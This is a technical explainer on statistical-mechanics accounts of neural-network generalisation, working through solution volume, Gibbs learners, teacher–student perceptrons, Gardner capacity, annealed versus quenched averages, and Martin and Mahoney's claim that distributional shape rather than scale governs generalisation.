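# Solution volume and distributional shape in statistical-mechanics accounts of generalisation

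## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

The statistical mechanics of learning is a field of physics and computer science that studies learning machines with methods from the physics of gases and magnets. Physicists cannot follow every molecule of a gas, so they work out what nearly all arrangements of the molecules have in common. The same approach works for a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Theorists consider every setting of the weights that fits the training examples and work out how well a typical one performs on new examples. Performing well on new examples is called generalisation. Physicists developed most of the theory in the 1980s and 1990s, for networks far smaller than today's.

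Charles Martin, a machine-learning consultant, and Michael Mahoney, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, want to extend the theory to large modern networks. In a one-sentence footnote to *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) write that in the statistical-mechanics approach, "generalization is related to volumes and thus the Shape of a distribution", more than its scale. The footnote supports a remark that their own theory, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, builds on statistical mechanics. They cite a textbook, Engel and Van den Broeck's *Statistical Mechanics of Learning* (2001), without a page number.

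Together with the use Martin and Mahoney make of it, the sentence amounts to three claims:

1. Solution volume governs generalisation. How well a learner does on new examples depends on how much of the space of possible weight settings fits the data.
2. Volume depends on the shape of a distribution more than on its scale.
3. The shape of a weight spectrum, a set of numbers computed from one layer of a trained network, therefore indicates how good the model is.

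Someone could accept that volume governs generalisation without accepting that volume depends on shape. A measure of spectral shape could also predict accuracy very well for reasons unrelated to volume, in which case the measure would be useful but the volume-based explanation of it would be wrong.

### Errors, weight space and volume

Engel and Van den Broeck open with an example small enough to check by hand. They train a perceptron, the simplest neural network, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. The first ten of its 20 inputs represent one binary number and the last ten another, and the right output is +1 when the first number is larger. One perfect set of weights is 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1 for the first number, and the same values with a minus sign for the second. The perceptron has to find its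 own weights, starting from random values and adjusting them after each mistake until it gets every training example right.

The *training error* is the fraction of training examples that the model gets wrong. The *generalisation error*, written ε, is the probability that the trained model is wrong on a new example from the same source. Here one can compute ε exactly by testing the model on all 2²⁰ (about a million) possible inputs. With no training, ε is 0.5, the same as guessing. Averaged over 1,000 random training sets, it is already small after a few hundred examples, partly because a few weights determine most of the answers. Correct weights on the top three digits of each number are enough to get 15/16 of all inputs right, because those digits tie only one time in eight and guessing is right on half of the ties.

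Engel and Van den Broeck's more general explanation is that a perceptron can express only a limited set of rules, so a modest number of examples is enough to pick out a good one. Volume is a way to make "limited" precise. Each point in *weight space* is one complete setting of the weights. For this perceptron, the space has 20 dimensions. The *prior measure* is a probability distribution over weight space that the theorist chooses before seeing any data, for instance one that treats all directions as equally likely. The *solution volume* is the share of the prior measure held by weight settings that fit the training data, so it is 1 before the first label. *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves* (1991) already defined volume this way, as the prior probability of everything still consistent with the labels so far, though its prior covers rules and not weights.

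A perceptron with two inputs illustrates the definition. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number never changes the sign of the weighted sum, so only the direction of the weight vector matters, and the possible directions form a circle. If the prior measure is uniform on this circle, one labelled example, say with inputs (1, 1), rules out half the directions and leaves a solution volume of 1/2. A second example with inputs (1, −1), at right angles to the first, rules out half of the remaining directions, leaving a solution volume of 1/4.

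### Temperature, entropy and free energy

Which of the surviving weight settings does training deliver? The theory's usual idealisation is the *Gibbs learner*, which draws one of them at random, in proportion to the prior measure. No practical training program does this. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, assume something a little looser, that training is a noisy process and ends in a *Gibbs distribution* with a *temperature*. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, gives the formula. If a weight setting w makes E(w) training errors, then at temperature T its probability density, relative to the prior measure, is

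P(w) = e^(−E(w)/T) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(−E(w)/T) over the prior measure, the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each further mistake divides the density by the same factor. Near zero temperature only the settings with the fewest errors survive, and at very high temperature the data cease to matter and the distribution falls back to the prior.

On the circle, a quarter of the directions make no errors on the two examples, half make one and a quarter make two. At T = 1, the Gibbs distribution gives these groups probabilities of about 53, 39 and 7 per cent.

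*Entropy* is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that make a given number of errors. It is ln(1/2), or −0.69, for one error and ln(1/4), or −1.39, for no errors. Because more weight settings make one error than none, low error and high entropy favour different settings, and temperature determines how much entropy counts relative to error. Above a temperature of about 1.44, the one-error half of the circle becomes more probable than the error-free quarter.

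*Free energy* rolls the two into a single number. Here it means −ln Z, minus the logarithm of the solution volume, with imperfect settings counted at a discount that depends on the temperature. On the circle it is 0.76 at T = 1 and rises to 1.39 as the temperature falls to zero, where Z is just the solution volume of 1/4. Low free energy means large volume. (Biehl, like most physicists, also multiplies by the temperature. At any fixed temperature above zero that changes the units and leaves the ranking alone.)

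### Typical cases and worst cases

Martin and Mahoney set this approach against classical statistical learning theory, which starts from a different question. A classical theorist wants a guarantee: however unlucky the choice of rule, how far apart can training error and generalisation error be? For a single rule that somebody picked in advance, the answer is a matter of sampling, like an opinion poll. About 185 examples are enough to bring the two errors within 0.1 of each other with 95 per cent confidence. But a learner picks its rule after looking at the data, and may pick the very rule that the data happen to flatter. So the theorist asks for a guarantee that holds for every available rule at once. With |F| rules and m examples, the probability that any of them is off by more than δ is at most

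2|F| e^(−2mδ²).

For a class of 2²⁰ rules the same accuracy and confidence now take 878 examples.

When the weights can take any real value, the number of rules may be infinite, so theorists replace the count with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The resulting bounds hold for any target rule and any source of inputs. But Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, point out that these bounds depend on the problem only through the VC dimension, so they are the same for every learning algorithm and target rule. They were responding to experiments in which Zhang and colleagues trained large networks to fit randomly labelled data. A network that can do this has, in effect, an unlimited VC dimension, which makes the bound useless.

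Physicists study the typical case. They fix a source of inputs and a kind of target rule, then average over possible training sets. They also let the numbers of examples and weights grow together at a constant ratio. This ratio of examples to weights is the *load*, written r here; 40 examples for 20 weights is a load of 2. The result is an estimate of the learning curve itself, whereas classical theory gives an upper bound on it. The bound and the curve can differ in shape as well as height, since the bound can slope gently downwards while the true error stays high and then suddenly drops. Martin and Mahoney's main complaint about the classical bounds is that they hide this sort of behaviour.

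The drawback is that the assumptions are unrealistic. Biehl, for instance, assumes that the components of each input are independent random numbers, so the data have none of the clusters one would expect in real images or text, and that the target rule is itself a perceptron. Martin and Hinrichs (2025) acknowledge in *SETOL*, a long attempt to derive the spectral measures from statistical mechanics, that the older theory offers only qualitative analogies for large modern networks.

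The idea of "scale" comes from the step classical theory took after the VC dimension. The known bounds on the VC dimension of a neural network grow at least in proportion to the number of weights, yet networks often did well with far fewer training examples than weights. Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than…*, replaced the VC dimension with a measure that uses the network's raw output, before its sign is taken. He required this output to be correct by at least a margin γ, and counted how many input points a class of networks can label in every possible way with that margin. For two-layer networks whose output weights have absolute values adding up to at most A, the count is at most about A²n/γ², where n is the dimension of the input, ignoring minor factors. This bound does not depend on the number of hidden units, so it holds for networks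 of any width.

Doubling the allowed weights quadruples that count, and doubling the margin as well brings it back to where it was, so the count depends on the size of the weights relative to the margin. The dependence is steeper in deeper networks. For a network of ℓ layers, the part of Bartlett's bound added to the training mistakes grows like A to the power ℓ(ℓ+1)/2, so doubling A in a three-layer network multiplies that part by 64. Bartlett took this as support for penalising large weights and stopping training early, which practitioners already did to keep weights small.

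Given a result like that, it is natural to measure a trained network's norm, which is the overall size of its weights. Martin and Mahoney summarise the reasoning as a bound on scale leading to a bound on generalisation. Smaller weights lower the upper bound on error, but the error of a particular network need not fall with it. In the contest networks, the norm and the error often moved in opposite directions when only the training settings changed.

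### Shape, scale and the missing distribution

Multiplying every number in the list 1, 2, 3, 10 by ten changes only the list's scale. If the numbers are instead replaced with four 4s, the shape changes even though the total stays the same.

| List | Total | Largest | Largest as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 16 | 10 | 0.625 |
| 10, 20, 30, 100 | 160 | 100 | 0.625 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

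A *scale measure* is a number that changes when all the weights are multiplied by a constant, such as the total or the largest value. A *shape measure*, such as the share in the last column, stays the same under that multiplication. A scale measure can also change when only the shape changes, as the largest value did when it fell from 10 to 4.

Martin and Mahoney apply the distinction to the *weight spectrum*. For a layer with weight matrix W, this is the distribution of the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, each of which measures how strongly the layer stretches its input along one direction. The sum of the eigenvalues is the square of the Frobenius norm, and the largest eigenvalue is the square of the spectral norm. The 2021 paper uses the logarithms of these two quantities as its scale measures. Its main shape measure is the *tail exponent* α, found by fitting a density proportional to λ^(−α) to the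 large eigenvalues. Multiplying every eigenvalue by a constant changes the scale but not α. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with relatively more very large eigenvalues. According to heavy-tailed self-regularisation, better networks have smaller exponents, down to about 2.

The word "distribution" in the footnote probably means the distribution over weight settings, as it does in the textbook that Martin and Mahoney cite. There, Engel and Van den Broeck say that a learning rule with random elements produces a whole distribution of weight vectors, and they describe learning as "a reshaping of this probability distribution". Martin and Mahoney used "volume" in a corresponding sense in 2017, to mean the volume of weight vectors that still agree with the target rule after a given number of examples. On this reading, the footnote is close to ordinary physics, but it gives no method for inspecting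 a trained network, because a trained network is a single point in weight space and has no shape to measure.

The other candidate is the spectrum of one weight matrix, which is what the capitalised terms "Shape" and "Scale" refer to in the rest of the 2021 paper. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so a distribution over their possible values has 262,144 dimensions. The layer's spectrum is just 512 numbers, which anyone with the weights file can compute.

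Martin and Mahoney do not say which distribution they mean. The sentence may start with one and end with the other, in which case the step marked by "thus" needs an argument that the footnote leaves out. A remark by Martin and Hinrichs in the later theory makes it harder to believe that the textbook physics already contained that argument. They observe that existing theories, including statistical mechanics, usually deal better with scale information, such as the largest eigenvalue, than with shape information, such as α. If "distribution" means the spectrum, that is nearly the opposite of what the footnote attributes to the field.

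## How can the volume of solutions predict errors on new examples?

The claim that solution volume governs generalisation rests on a short argument about which weight settings survive the training data. Suppose that a Gibbs learner at zero temperature has fitted some examples and receives one more. Some of the surviving settings produce the right label and remain solutions. The rest drop out. Because the learner picks among the survivors at random, the fraction that remains is also the probability that it would have labelled the new example correctly. If the solution volume is V before the new example and V′ after it,

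probability of a correct answer = V′/V.

On the circle of the two-input perceptron, the second example reduced the volume from 1/2 to 1/4, so a learner that had seen only the first example had an even chance of classifying the second correctly. If a new example reduces the volume from V to V′, the average of V′/V over new examples is 1 − ε, where ε is the expected error rate on new examples.

The relation so far is exact. It ties the error to the rate at which the volume shrinks, not to the volume's size. Before the first example, the volume is at its maximum of 1 and the learner is usually guessing.

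### Why inaccurate settings disappear first

To predict ε before seeing any data, theorists group the weight settings by their generalisation error. A setting with error ε labels a random example correctly with probability 1 − ε, so it labels n independent examples all correctly with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 100 examples, this probability is about 37 per cent if the error is 0.01 and about 1 in 38,000 if the error is 0.1.

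Write Ω₀(ε) for the prior volume of the settings with error ε. After n examples the volume that remains at that error is, on average,

Ωₙ(ε) = Ω₀(ε) (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The typical error of a Gibbs learner is the error at which this product peaks. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues call the groups "error shells" and use them to account for differences between rules that the classical analysis ignores. A classical bound gives every rule with an error above some threshold the survival probability of a rule exactly at the threshold, although most of these rules may have much higher errors and be eliminated much sooner.

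The simplest nontrivial case has two shells. Suppose one millionth of the prior volume has zero error and the rest has an error of one half, the same as chance. Each training example removes, on average, half of what remains of the second shell and none of the zero-error shell.

| Examples | Useless volume left | Good share of the solutions | Error of a Gibbs learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% | 50% |
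| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.1% | 49.9% |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 51% | 24.4% |
| 30 | 0.00000000093 | 99.9% | 0.05% |

At every stage, the learner picks at random from the settings that fit all the examples so far, with no preference for good ones. After ten examples, it has almost certainly picked a useless setting that fits all ten by chance. After 30, hardly any useless settings still fit, so a random pick is almost certain to be a good one.

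Good settings can therefore be extremely rare initially. Good and bad settings occupy equal volumes after about log₂(1/p) examples, where p is the good settings' share of the prior volume. Reducing p from one millionth to one billionth raises the number of examples needed from about 20 to about 30.

The toy case also helps with the question of whether a larger solution volume means a lower error. Since the volume starts at 1, multiplying the ratios V′/V from the first example to the last gives the final volume. In *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron*, Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2026) describe this volume in Bayesian terms as the probability that the prior assigned to the observed labels, or the evidence. So when two networks fit the same examples, the one with the larger volume has the better overall record of predicting each label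 from the earlier ones.

A network can predict well over a whole sequence of examples and still have a high error at the end. For example, if every setting of a second network has an error of 0.3, its average solution volume after 30 examples is 0.7³⁰, or about 0.00002. This is some 22 times the toy network's volume, but the second network's error is still 30 per cent, while the toy network's is 0.05 per cent. The second network predicted the early labels better but never improved, and its volume falls below the toy network's after about 39 examples. The total volume is only a rough guide to the error at any given moment, which is determined by the mix of settings that make up the volume.

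### Entropy against the data

Real families of networks have a whole range of errors, and the prior volume at each error usually depends exponentially on the number of weights, N. It is convenient to take logarithms and divide by N. The entropy per weight is

s(ε) = (1/N) ln Ω₀(ε),

and with n = rN examples, where r is the load, the surviving volume becomes

Ωₙ(ε) = exp( N [ s(ε) + r ln(1 − ε) ] ).

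The entropy term in the square brackets, s(ε), is larger where there are more weight settings. In most models this favours high error, because bad settings far outnumber good ones. The data term, r ln(1 − ε), favours low error, because it is zero for a perfect setting and becomes more negative as the error grows. (Physicists call the data term, with its sign reversed, the energy.) At a low load the entropy term dominates, and a random solution is probably a poor one. Each further example strengthens the data term and so favours solutions with lower error.

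The factor N outside the brackets makes the outcome predictable. If the bracket is larger by 0.1 at one error than at another, the surviving volumes differ by a factor of about 22,000 in a network with 100 weights, and about 10⁴³ in a network with 1,000. Nearly all of the solution volume then lies very close to the error at which the bracket is largest, so a randomly chosen solution almost certainly has an error close to that value. We can therefore predict the error of a typical solution by finding where the bracket peaks.

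This is also why the physicists let n and N grow together at a constant ratio, because both the entropy and the data term matter only if that ratio is fixed. Martin and Mahoney explain that the data term becomes negligible if the network grows while the number of examples stays fixed, and that the entropy becomes negligible if the number of examples grows while the network stays the same size.

### A perceptron that learns from another perceptron

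In the standard worked example, a teacher perceptron with fixed weights labels the examples. The student, a perceptron of the same size, is given the labelled examples but not the teacher's weights. The prior measure is again uniform over all directions of the weights, which now form the surface of a sphere in N dimensions.

The student's error has a simple geometric meaning, which Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, derive from a picture of the two decision boundaries. Let θ be the angle between the two weight vectors. The boundaries cross at the same angle, and the two perceptrons disagree only about inputs that fall in the two wedges between them. When inputs point equally often in every direction, the wedges contain a fraction 2θ/2π of them, so

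ε = θ/π.

A student at right angles to the teacher has an error of one half, and one that points the same way has no error.

Next comes the entropy. On an ordinary globe, with the teacher at the north pole, all students at angle θ lie on a circle of latitude whose length is proportional to sin θ. In N dimensions the circle becomes a sphere of N − 2 dimensions, and its size is proportional to (sin θ) to the power N − 2. For large N this gives, apart from a constant,

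s(ε) = ln sin(πε).

The entropy is highest at ε = 1/2 because, in a space with many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the teacher. Almost every untrained student therefore gets about half of new examples wrong.

The typical error is therefore the value of ε that maximises

ln sin(πε) + r ln(1 − ε).

At a load of 10, the competition looks like this:

| Error ε | Entropy term | Data term | Sum |
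|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −6.93 | −6.93 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | −3.57 | −3.78 |
| 0.2 | −0.53 | −2.23 | −2.76 |
| 0.089 | −1.29 | −0.93 | −2.22 |
| 0.03 | −2.36 | −0.30 | −2.67 |
| 0.01 | −3.46 | −0.10 | −3.56 |

The volume of solutions peaks at an error of about 0.089. Students with an error of 0.01 are more likely to fit the data, but there are too few of them. Students with an error of 0.2 are much more common initially, but too few of them fit the data. With 100 weights, the volume near 0.089 is about 10²³ times the volume near 0.2.

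Setting the slope of the sum to zero gives the equation π cot(πε) = r/(1 − ε), which one can solve at any load. The typical error is about 0.35 at a load of 1, 0.27 at 2, 0.16 at 5 and 0.047 at 20. For small errors the sine is nearly proportional to ε and ln(1 − ε) is nearly −ε, so the quantity to maximise is ln ε − rε. Its slope, 1/ε − r, is zero when

ε ≈ 1/r.

Halving the error requires twice as many examples. Martin and Mahoney note that this smooth decline agrees with classical theory. When the learner can represent the target, the classical upper bound on the error also falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, apart from logarithmic factors. For this machine, the classical bound already had the right form, and the volume argument adds an estimate of the typical error. Other machines, including a perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1, have learning curves with sudden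 drops.

### What the calculation assumes

The derivation needs a target that the student can represent. In the toy case, removing the good millionth of the prior volume would leave only settings with an error of one half, and no amount of data would improve the learner. When the student can match the target closely but not exactly, every setting eventually makes a mistake on the training data and the solution volume falls to zero, so the learner must be allowed some training errors. Theorists can allow for them by using a positive temperature, but the simple version of the calculation becomes unreliable. Seung and colleagues found that their approximations generally gave the wrong shape for the learning curve when the network could not represent the rule.

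The factor (1 − ε)ⁿ assumes that the training examples are independent and come from the same source as the test examples. Twenty copies of one example remove no more volume than a single copy. If the test inputs come from a different source, a parameter setting's chance of fitting all the training examples is a poor predictor of its test error.

The predicted error also depends on the prior measure, because the entropy s(ε) describes how the prior spreads its volume over errors. The uniform sphere is a convenient choice for a perceptron, but a prior that put more volume near the teacher would give a lower typical error from the same examples. The input distribution matters too, since ε equals θ/π only if the inputs favour no direction.

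The calculation describes a Gibbs learner, but a real training program may be more likely to reach some solutions than others of equal volume. Whether gradient descent on modern networks comes close to a Gibbs learner is an empirical question.

The last assumption is in the words "on average". The formula for Ωₙ(ε) averages the volume over all possible training sets, and the calculation then takes the logarithm of that average. Physicists call this the *annealed approximation*. A learner, however, has only one training set. To find what happens for a typical one, theorists must take the logarithm of the volume before averaging. This *quenched* average is much harder to calculate.

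The two can differ greatly in the toy case. Suppose that all the useless settings compute the same rule, so that they survive or disappear together. After ten examples they have disappeared in 1,023 training sets out of 1,024, and every remaining solution is good. In the other training set they all survive, with a volume of almost 1. That set raises the average useless volume to 0.00098, so the annealed formula gives a good share of 0.1 per cent when the share is almost always 100 per cent. The figures in the first table are right only if the useless settings compute a great many unrelated rules, so that the fraction that survives is close to the average in each training set.

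Real networks lie between these extremes, because settings that are close together tend to make the same mistakes. The average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, so, as Lucibello and Malatesta point out, the annealed calculation gives an upper limit on the typical log-volume, but it gives only an estimate of the error. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (Ariosto, 2024) works through the perceptron calculation and reports that the result disagrees with experiments for this reason. The quenched calculation keeps the inverse law but lowers the typical error at large loads from 1/r to about 0.625/r.

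Theorists accept the inaccuracy because the annealed calculation is much simpler. Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine from*, still use the annealed calculation for networks with a hidden layer, including those with more hidden units than inputs.

### Gardner's volume and the limit of two patterns per weight

The idea of measuring a volume in weight space came from research on memory. In the 1980s physicists studied networks that store patterns, each a list of +1s and −1s with one entry per neuron. A network stores a pattern if every neuron, given the signals from all the others, stays in the state the pattern assigns to it. Researchers usually asked how many patterns a particular learning rule could store.

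Elizabeth Gardner asked instead how many patterns the best possible network could store. Gardner (1987) first showed that this capacity rises when the patterns are correlated with one another, and she published the full method in 1988 in *The space of interactions in neural network models*. As Mézard (1989) explains in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, she considered all possible networks and calculated the fraction of their volume that stores every pattern. The problem splits up neuron by neuron, because each neuron's incoming weights have to satisfy separate conditions. Each neuron is then a perceptron that has to reproduce a list of random labels. Since only the direction of these weights matters, the calculation fixes their overall size.

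This fraction is the solution volume for random labels, and physicists now call it the *Gardner volume*. It measures how much the perceptron can memorise. Random labels follow no rule, so the error on new examples stays at one half whatever the learner does.

A large perceptron can almost never fit more than two random labels per weight, but the average volume of solutions does not show this limit. Each new random label is as likely to agree with a given weight setting as to disagree, so it halves the average volume. After n labels the average volume is 2⁻ⁿ, which is never zero.

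Counting the labellings in the two-weight case shows why. Each input defines a straight line through the centre of the circle of weight directions, and this line cuts the circle in two places. With n inputs there are 2n arcs, and all the directions within one arc give the same labels. Three inputs therefore allow six of the eight possible labellings. With four inputs and two weights, the load is 2, and the weights can produce eight of the 16 labellings, exactly half.

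The same holds in higher dimensions. For n inputs in general position, the fraction of labellings that a perceptron with N weights can produce equals the probability of getting fewer than N heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This fraction is exactly one half at n = 2N. With 1,000 weights, it is about 99 per cent for 1,900 inputs and about 1.5 per cent for 2,100, and this drop becomes sharper as the number of weights grows.

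The count gives the load at which solutions run out, and Gardner calculated how their volume shrinks as the load approaches that point. For a perceptron whose weights can take any real value, the solutions form a single convex region, so the straight path between two solutions never leaves it once the weights are rescaled to the fixed length. As the load approaches 2, this region contracts until any two solutions point in almost the same direction, and the typical log-volume per weight falls to minus infinity. The average volume is still 2⁻ⁿ, because a few sets of labels leave a large region and dominate the average. Gardner therefore had to average the logarithm, which she did with the *replica trick*, a method that physicists use without a general proof. *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem* later proved her result.

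Her formula also covers the stricter requirement that every label be correct by a margin of at least k, measured in units of the typical size of the weighted sum. The critical load is 1 divided by the average of (u + k)², where u is a random number from the standard bell curve and values of u below −k contribute zero to the average. With no margin, the average is 1/2 and the critical load is 2 patterns per weight. The critical load drops to about 0.52 with a margin of 1.

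When each weight can only be +1 or −1, there are 2ᴺ settings, and the average number that fit n random labels is 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ. This falls below 1 once n exceeds N, so in this case the annealed calculation does give a limit of one pattern per weight. The true limit is lower. Mézard wrote in 1989 that it was unknown; Lucibello and Malatesta give it as 0.833 patterns per weight, a value that mathematicians proved only in 2024. Just before the last solutions disappear, two chosen at random still differ in about 22 per cent of their weights, so the solutions do not converge to a single point as they do when the weights are continuous.

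### From storage to learning

Replacing the random labels with a teacher's labels turns Gardner's question about memory into one about generalisation. In his lecture, the physicist Krzakala traces this teacher–student setting to Carnevali and Patarnello in 1987, followed in 1989 by Tishby, Levin and Solla and by Gardner and Bernard Derrida.

Levin, Tishby and Solla gave the approach a general form in *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990). They required that the weights that minimise the training error also be the weights that make the data most probable. Errors add across examples, while the probabilities of independent examples multiply. An exponential turns sums into products, so the requirement leads to the Gibbs distribution. From this they calculated the probability of a correct prediction on an independent example, which is the general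 version of the ratio V′/V, and found that it correlated strongly with how well a network generalised. They also used it to choose the best architecture for a test problem and to estimate how many examples a simple learner needs.

The argument is ordinary probability and depends little on physics. Bilbro and Van den Bout (1992), in *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory*, derived the same theory without statistical mechanics and showed that it applies to any problem of fitting a model to data. The methods for calculating the volumes when there are many weights come from physics.

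The inverse law also extends beyond the perceptron. In *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found that the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples whenever the training error is a smooth function of continuous weights. Their longer 1992 paper presented both the annealed approximation and a high-temperature limit.

The high-temperature limit applies to a learner that tolerates many mistakes. Each mistake costs a setting a factor of e^(−1/T) in the Gibbs distribution, so one example multiplies the contribution of a setting with error ε on average by

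1 − ε (1 − e^(−1/T)).

Near zero temperature this is 1 − ε. At a high temperature it is close to e^(−ε/T), so the data term for the whole training set is −rε/T, which depends on the load and the temperature only through their ratio. A learner at twice the temperature therefore needs twice as many examples to reach the same error. Because there are so many examples and each has so little effect, random differences between training sets average out, and the annealed and quenched calculations agree.

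## When is the volume argument exact, and what can be proved in general?

When the load r is large, the annealed calculation gives a perceptron error of about 1/r instead of 0.625/r, because a few unusual training sets can dominate an average of volumes.

### Averaging the logarithm

Suppose each new example multiplies the solution volume by either 0.9 (a mild example) or 0.1 (a severe one), with equal probability. The average factor is 0.5, so the average volume after 20 examples is 0.5²⁰, or about one millionth. A typical training set has ten mild examples and ten severe ones, which leaves a volume of 0.9¹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The average is about 27,000 times larger. About two thirds of the average comes from training sets with at least 18 mild examples, which make up only about one in 5,000 sets.

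Taking the logarithm first turns the product into a sum, and a sum of many independent terms stays close to its average. Urbanczik (2002), in *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks*, finds that the variance of the log-volume per weight shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of weights. Nearly every training set of a given size therefore gives the same value, which is the quenched average.

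The average of a logarithm is hard to calculate, but averages of whole-number powers are much easier. If k is a whole number, Vᵏ is the volume of all groups of k students, or "replicas", that each fit the same examples. Because the examples are independent, its average splits into identical factors, one per example. The replica method finds a formula for this average, treats k as a continuous number and lets it shrink to zero. There

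(average of Vᵏ − 1) / k → average of ln V.

In the example above, the average of Vᵏ is ((0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ)/2)²⁰. Setting k = 1 gives the annealed answer, 0.5²⁰. The slope of this average at k = 0 is 20 ln 0.3, which is the logarithm of the typical volume.

For a real network, the replica method relies on two unproven assumptions. The first is that a formula that is right for every whole number of replicas also holds for the values in between, where it may be wrong. The second, which theorists usually make, is replica symmetry, meaning that every pair of replicas is equally similar. Urbanczik notes that replica symmetry fails when a perceptron has more random labels than it can fit, and also at low temperatures when noise in the labels means that every student makes training errors.

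### Exact curves for the perceptron

Urbanczik applies the method to learning by calculating the typical volume of solutions at each angle to the teacher and finding the angle where that volume is largest. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* (Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, 1997) lists the resulting error for a Gibbs learner alongside the errors of two better learners.

| Learner | Error at large loads | Approximate error at a load of 20 |
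|---|---|---|
| A random solution (Gibbs) | 0.625/r | 3.1% |
| The solution with the widest margin | 0.5005/r | 2.5% |
| A majority vote of all solutions (Bayes-optimal) | 0.442/r | 2.2% |

The vote beats a random solution by a factor of √2. The student's prior treats all directions alike, so nothing in the data distinguishes the teacher from any other solution. Two random solutions therefore typically make the same angle with each other as each makes with the teacher. If R is the cosine of that angle, the average of all solutions, taken as unit vectors, has length √R, and the cosine of its angle with the teacher is R/√R = √R. For small angles, taking the square root of the cosine divides the angle by √2, which reduces 0.625 to 0.442.

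*Neural Networks* also gives 0.44/r for the Bayes-optimal classifier. A simple perceptron can implement this classifier when there are very many weights, although *Neural Networks* says it cannot. The average of all solutions is itself a perceptron, and Buhot and colleagues reached 0.44/r by training single perceptrons with gradient descent on a specially designed cost function.

All three learners face the same solution volume, yet the Gibbs learner makes 41 per cent more errors than the vote.

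These results came from the replica method, so for decades mathematicians regarded them as conjectures. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved the formula behind them for a broad family of one-layer models. Their theorem gives the typical log-volume, the overlap between a random solution and the teacher, and the lowest error that any learner can reach. The theorem assumes that the inputs are random with independent components, and that the learner knows both the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn and the rule that turns a weighted sum into a label.

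Practical training methods do not draw random solutions or take votes over all of them. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, proved an error formula for classifiers that minimise a convex loss plus a penalty on large weights. With the best penalty, logistic regression and the hinge loss come extremely close to the Bayes-optimal error, and at large loads their errors fall at the same rate. The usual margin-based bounds do not predict this near-optimal performance. Ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares, does poorly.

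Networks with several layers are much harder to analyse. Urbanczik wrote in 2002 that physicists could analyse two-layer networks only when the inputs far outnumbered the hidden units. In 2024, Ariosto derived a closed formula for the error of a network with one hidden layer on a regression task, in the more realistic regime where the number of training examples grows in proportion to the width. For deeper networks, he obtained only an approximate expression for Z, the weighted solution volume. He also derived an asymptotic error bound for deep networks that depends on the size of the last layer and not on the total number of weights.

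### The jump to perfect generalisation

If every weight of both teacher and student must be +1 or −1, the error no longer declines smoothly to zero. There are now 2ᴺ settings, so one can count them instead of measuring volumes. A student that differs from the teacher in a fraction p of its weights has an error ε with p = sin²(πε/2), and the logarithm of the number of such students, per weight, is

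s(ε) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Adding the data term r ln(1 − ε) gives the logarithm, per weight, of the average number of students that still fit the examples.

| Error ε | Load 1.0 | Load 1.3 | Load 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the teacher) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | −0.022 | −0.054 |
| 0.25 | 0.129 | 0.043 | −0.044 |
| 0.3 | 0.152 | 0.045 | −0.062 |
| 0.4 | 0.134 | −0.019 | −0.173 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.208 | −0.416 |

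At a load of 1.0 the peak is near an error of 0.33, and students there outnumber the teacher exponentially. At 1.3 the peak has moved only to about 0.28. By 1.6 every entry except the teacher's is negative, so in a large network there is almost no chance that a wrong student survives. The most common error among the solutions has jumped to zero without passing through small values.

Martin and Mahoney trace the difference to the behaviour of the entropy near zero error. With continuous weights, more accurate students occupy smaller volumes, so the entropy falls to minus infinity as the error approaches zero, and the peak can approach zero error only gradually. With binary weights, the teacher is a single setting with an entropy of zero. As the error ε increases from zero, the entropy at first rises only like ε² ln(1/ε), while the data term falls like rε. The data term is larger for small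 ε, so few students very close to the teacher survive. The main peak is further away, and its height sinks below zero before it can reach the teacher. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* compares this drop to a first-order phase transition in a solid.

In this annealed calculation the last wrong students disappear at a load of 1.448. The true threshold is lower, because a few training sets with many surviving students again inflate the average. Replica calculations usually put it at 1.245. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes exponentially many solutions below the threshold and typically only the teacher above it. Barbier and colleagues proved the formula that produces the jump and evaluated it numerically at about 1.249, without a formal bound on the numerical error. The small difference between 1.245 and 1.249 does not affect the argument.

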